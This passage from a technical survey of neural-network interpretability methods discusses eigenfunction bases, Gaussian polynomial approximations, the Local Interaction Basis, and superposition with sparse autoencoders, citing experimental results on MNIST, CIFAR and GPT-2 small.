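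Ten outputs span at most ten dimensions of function space, so some set of ten orthonormal functions can always express them. The finding is that the ten strongest eigenfunctions of a much wider layer (512 units in ResNet18) form such a set, and that the remaining eigenvalues are far smaller. The layer has therefore discarded nearly everything that the outputs do not use. The number of eigenfunctions required depends on the number of outputs rather than the number of classes. When Nam and colleagues trained ResNet18 to report an MNIST digit as a single number, one eigenfunction besides the constant was enough.

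They also describe several exceptions:

- A fully connected network with four layers, trained on CIFAR-10, used an effective number of about 35 eigenfunctions.
- VGG16 used many more than 100 on CIFAR-100 when they removed batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations during training. Its test accuracy was 21.7%, compared with 72.0% with batch normalisation.
- ResNet18 used more than 100 on CIFAR-100 when the learning rate was small.
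- On CIFAR-10, ResNet18 reached the minimal set only when the training set had somewhere between 1,000 and 5,000 images or more.
- A convolutional network with only its last layer trained spread its output over many eigenfunctions, yet still classified 96.8% of MNIST test images correctly.

A network can concentrate on a few eigenfunctions without learning anything useful, as in the shuffled-label experiments of Göring and colleagues. ResNet18 concentrated on ten even when the CIFAR-10 labels were random. In another experiment, the first ten pixels of each MNIST image encoded a label, which was correct in the training images and random in the test images. A fully trained network concentrated on ten eigenfunctions that it used to read the encoded label, and its test accuracy was 10.0%. A network with only its last layer trained used the whole image and reached 74.4%.

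The eigenfunctions are also hard to interpret individually. The first is nearly constant. In the ten-class ResNet18, the next nine have almost equal eigenvalues, so any rotation of them would work about as well, and their individual coefficients mean little. If the classifier is perfect and the classes are equally common, the same ten dimensions have a more readable basis with one function per class, equal to √10 for images of that class and 0 for all others. This basis shows that the network separates the classes, but not how it does so.

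Nam and colleagues limit their method to the last layer because it assumes a linear relation between a layer's features and the output. Earlier layers also caused a statistical problem because some had more than 10,000 units, while the test set had 10,000 images. With so few images, a weighted sum of that many activations can match almost any list of values, so the layer appears able to express every target.

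### Polynomials under a Gaussian approximation

Another approach keeps a fixed, readable family of functions and simplifies q. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) replaces the data with a Gaussian distribution that has the same mean and covariance, or with a mixture of such Gaussians, one for each class. It then calculates the polynomial, up to a chosen degree, that best approximates a network with one hidden layer. For standard Gaussian inputs, this polynomial is the network's Hermite expansion cut off at that degree.

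The calculation needs no samples. For the linear part, it uses Stein's lemma, which for a zero-mean Gaussian input states that

E[φ(z)x_j] = Cov(z, x_j) E[φ′(z)],

where z is a hidden unit's weighted sum. An average over hundreds of pixels thus reduces to an average over one Gaussian variable, and for ReLU that average has a simple formula.

Belrose and Rigg applied the method to a ReLU network trained on MNIST. The exact calculation of the quadratic approximation under the mixture was too large, so they started from the solution for standard Gaussian inputs and refined it on samples from the mixture. The refined approximation explained over 95% of the variance of the network's outputs. The linear approximation began to get sharply worse between training steps 500 and 1,000 and continued to do so until about step 4,000, while the quadratic one hardly changed. The network was therefore adding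 mainly quadratic terms during this period, which fits the tendency to learn low-degree terms first.

The 95% figure is for artificial images drawn from the Gaussian mixture, but another test used real images. The linear approximation has ten outputs, so it responds to at most ten directions in the 784-dimensional pixel space. Removing the four most important directions from the test images lowered the original network's accuracy to below 50%, and removing all ten brought it close to chance, although people could still read the digits. The linear coefficients, which were calculated using the Gaussian mixture, therefore identified directions that the network also relies on for real images.

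MNIST is an easy case, because samples from such a mixture are hard to distinguish from real digits. The method also needs a lot of memory, since a polynomial of degree n for a layer with k input dimensions and d units requires an array of about d·kⁿ numbers. Belrose and Rigg conclude that degree 2 is the practical limit for large networks, and that their approach is of little use by itself when the best quadratic fits poorly.

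### Polynomials inside language models

Hermite expansions work well in theories of random networks. *Asymptotic Study of In-context Learning with Random Transformers through Equivalent Models* (2025) proves that, in a certain large-size limit, a random transformer with a nonlinear layer has the same error as a polynomial model when learning a task from examples in its input. Trained language models do not meet the proof's assumptions, so experiments are needed to test whether polynomials describe their layers.

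The simplest test uses a linear function, which has degree 1. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) fits the best linear function to the inputs and outputs of a transformer's MLP layer (the part that resembles a two-layer network), replaces the layer with that function, and measures how well the model still predicts text. The paper also describes a numerical difficulty that affects any basis for such inputs. Their condition numbers are typically 10⁷ to 10⁸, so they vary far more in some directions than in others. Rescaling all directions to equal variance then greatly magnifies any error in the directions that vary least.

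Polynomials of higher degree have so far fit poorly. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh (2026) subtracted the best linear fit from the output of each MLP layer in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, and tried to predict the remainder with polynomials of degree 2 to 7 in the 50 main directions of the layer's input. On the tenth of the tokens (words or pieces of words) with the largest remainders, the polynomials explained at most 6% of the remainder's variance in layer 9 and 26% in layer 11. Fitting separate polynomials to clusters of tokens did not help in layer 9. The one exception was paragraph breaks in layer 11, where a cubic explained 45% of the variance.

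Balogh explains this by proposing that these layers behave like switches. Some units in layer 11 are active on most tokens but inactive on unusual ones, when another unit becomes active instead. Knowing only which units were active was enough to predict which tokens need nonlinear processing (79.2% accuracy, against 78.8% with their exact activations), although the exact activations helped to predict the size of the layer's output.

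Polynomials approximate switches slowly. Suppose a switch outputs +1 when a standard Gaussian input z is positive and −1 when it is negative. Its Hermite terms up to degree 7 contain 82% of its mean square, and those of the product of two independent switches contain only 61%. But the experiment does not rule out a good polynomial approximation. A complete polynomial of degree 7 in 50 variables has about 264 million coefficients, and the fits used only 100,000 tokens. The linear part had also been removed already, so a polynomial that explains only a small share of the remainder could still, together with the linear part, fit the whole output well.

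### The Local Interaction Basis

One can also look for better axes in a layer's activation space instead of approximating the layer's function. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), at the safety organisation Apollo Research and elsewhere, tried this for every layer of a network in *The Local Interaction Basis*. They worked backwards from the output and chose each layer's axes in two steps.

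1. They centre the layer's activations, find the principal components, drop those with almost no variance, and rescale the rest to variance 1.
2. They calculate how each feature in the next layer responds to small changes along each direction in this one, over the whole data set. A singular value decomposition of these derivatives gives a new set of axes. They drop the axes that barely affect the next layer and scale the rest by their effect.

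After the first step, the activations along the axes are orthonormal functions under q, but they would remain so under any further rotation. The second step uses the derivatives to choose a rotation, aiming for each feature to affect only a few features in the next layer.

To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues counted how many connections between features they had to keep to preserve a network's performance, and compared that with the number needed when using principal components alone. In five small transformers that add modulo 113, the new basis needed fewer connections across the attention layer in all five, but across the MLP layer in only three. It also excluded more directions that had no effect on the output. It was better at isolating single Fourier frequencies in only one of the five networks.

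The gains were clearer on CIFAR-10, in fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 60 units. The new basis needed fewer connections in every layer of all five networks. In each layer, it also isolated one direction that separated animals from vehicles, whereas principal components spread this distinction over several directions. When Bushnaq and colleagues set the value along this direction to its average for the correct category, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. The intervention gives the network part of the answer, so accuracy should rise somewhat if the interpretation is right. However, these networks were weak classifiers, only slightly better than a linear model of the pixels.

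The method brought no substantial improvement on language models. In GPT-2 small, the first four features mostly tracked a token's position in the text, but principal components did much the same. Other features, chosen at random, had no clear meaning. One of them responded most strongly to "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and to surnames beginning with H, but this did not explain its moderate responses. The connections were slightly sparser than for principal components in some layers, but not enough to make the model easier to understand. The results for TinyStories-1M, a much smaller language model, were similar or somewhat better.

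Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the assumption behind the method fails for language models. A basis for a layer can't have more features than the layer has dimensions, but language models may represent more.

### More features than units

Superposition is the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has units, using directions that are not all at right angles. This works best if few features are active at once. To recover the features, researchers train sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. The dictionary is called overcomplete because it has more directions than the space has dimensions.

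Take a layer with two units and three directions at 120° to each other:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), d₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

Suppose each input contains exactly one of three equally common concepts, and the activation vector is the matching direction in the plane. The activations then vary equally in every direction of the plane, so principal component analysis has no preferred axes, and two axes are too few to give each concept its own. A dictionary with all three directions describes every input with a single nonzero coefficient, equal to 1.

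The coefficients are no longer unique. The three directions add up to zero, so adding the same number to all three coefficients doesn't change the vector. For example, d₁ is also −d₂ − d₃. Sparse autoencoders use a rule to select one list of coefficients, such as allowing only positive coefficients and penalising large or numerous ones, and a different rule can give a different list. Parseval's theorem also fails. The vector d₁ + d₂ has a squared length of 1, but its squared coefficients add up to 2.

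An expansion in function space is still possible, because orthogonality there does not depend on angles in the plane. Let c₁ be the function that equals 1 when the first concept is present and 0 otherwise, and define c₂ and c₃ similarly. No two concepts occur together, so the product of any two of these functions is always zero. Multiplied by √3, the functions are orthonormal under q.

A later ReLU unit can compute c₁ from the two activations. The dot product of the activation vector with d₁ is 1 for the first concept and −1/2 for the others, and ReLU turns the −1/2 into zero. Three such units give c₁, c₂ and c₃, and an output a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + a₃c₃ has the unique coefficients a₁/√3, a₂/√3 and a₃/√3. Superposition therefore limits methods that look for one axis per feature in a layer, such as the Local Interaction Basis. The space of functions can contain one orthogonal function per possible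 input, far more than the number of units.

There is still a good case for dictionaries, because real concepts are often correlated. If 10% of photographs show snow, 10% show a winter coat and 8% show both, the two have a correlation of 0.78. An orthonormal basis that includes the constant and the snow function has to replace the coat function with the part of it that snow does not predict, and that remainder is hardly a concept. A dictionary can keep both concepts. Bushnaq and colleagues judged the features from sparse autoencoders easier to interpret than their own, though they call this a subjective impression.

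Orthonormal functions are useful because, once the basis is fixed, each coefficient has one value and accounts for a definite share of the mean square output. A dictionary does not divide the output this way, and its directions may reflect the data as much as the network. Belrose and Rigg point out that researchers do not know to what extent sparse autoencoders learn features of the model rather than features of its inputs.

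They also suggest a possible compromise, which is to approximate each output of a transformer's MLP layer with a quadratic function and take the eigenvectors of each quadratic. For GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, this would give 768² = 589,824 directions, an overcomplete set derived from the weights. They did not test this on a transformer. Balogh's results for layers 9 and 11 suggest that quadratics would miss most of the nonlinear behaviour on the tokens where it is strongest.
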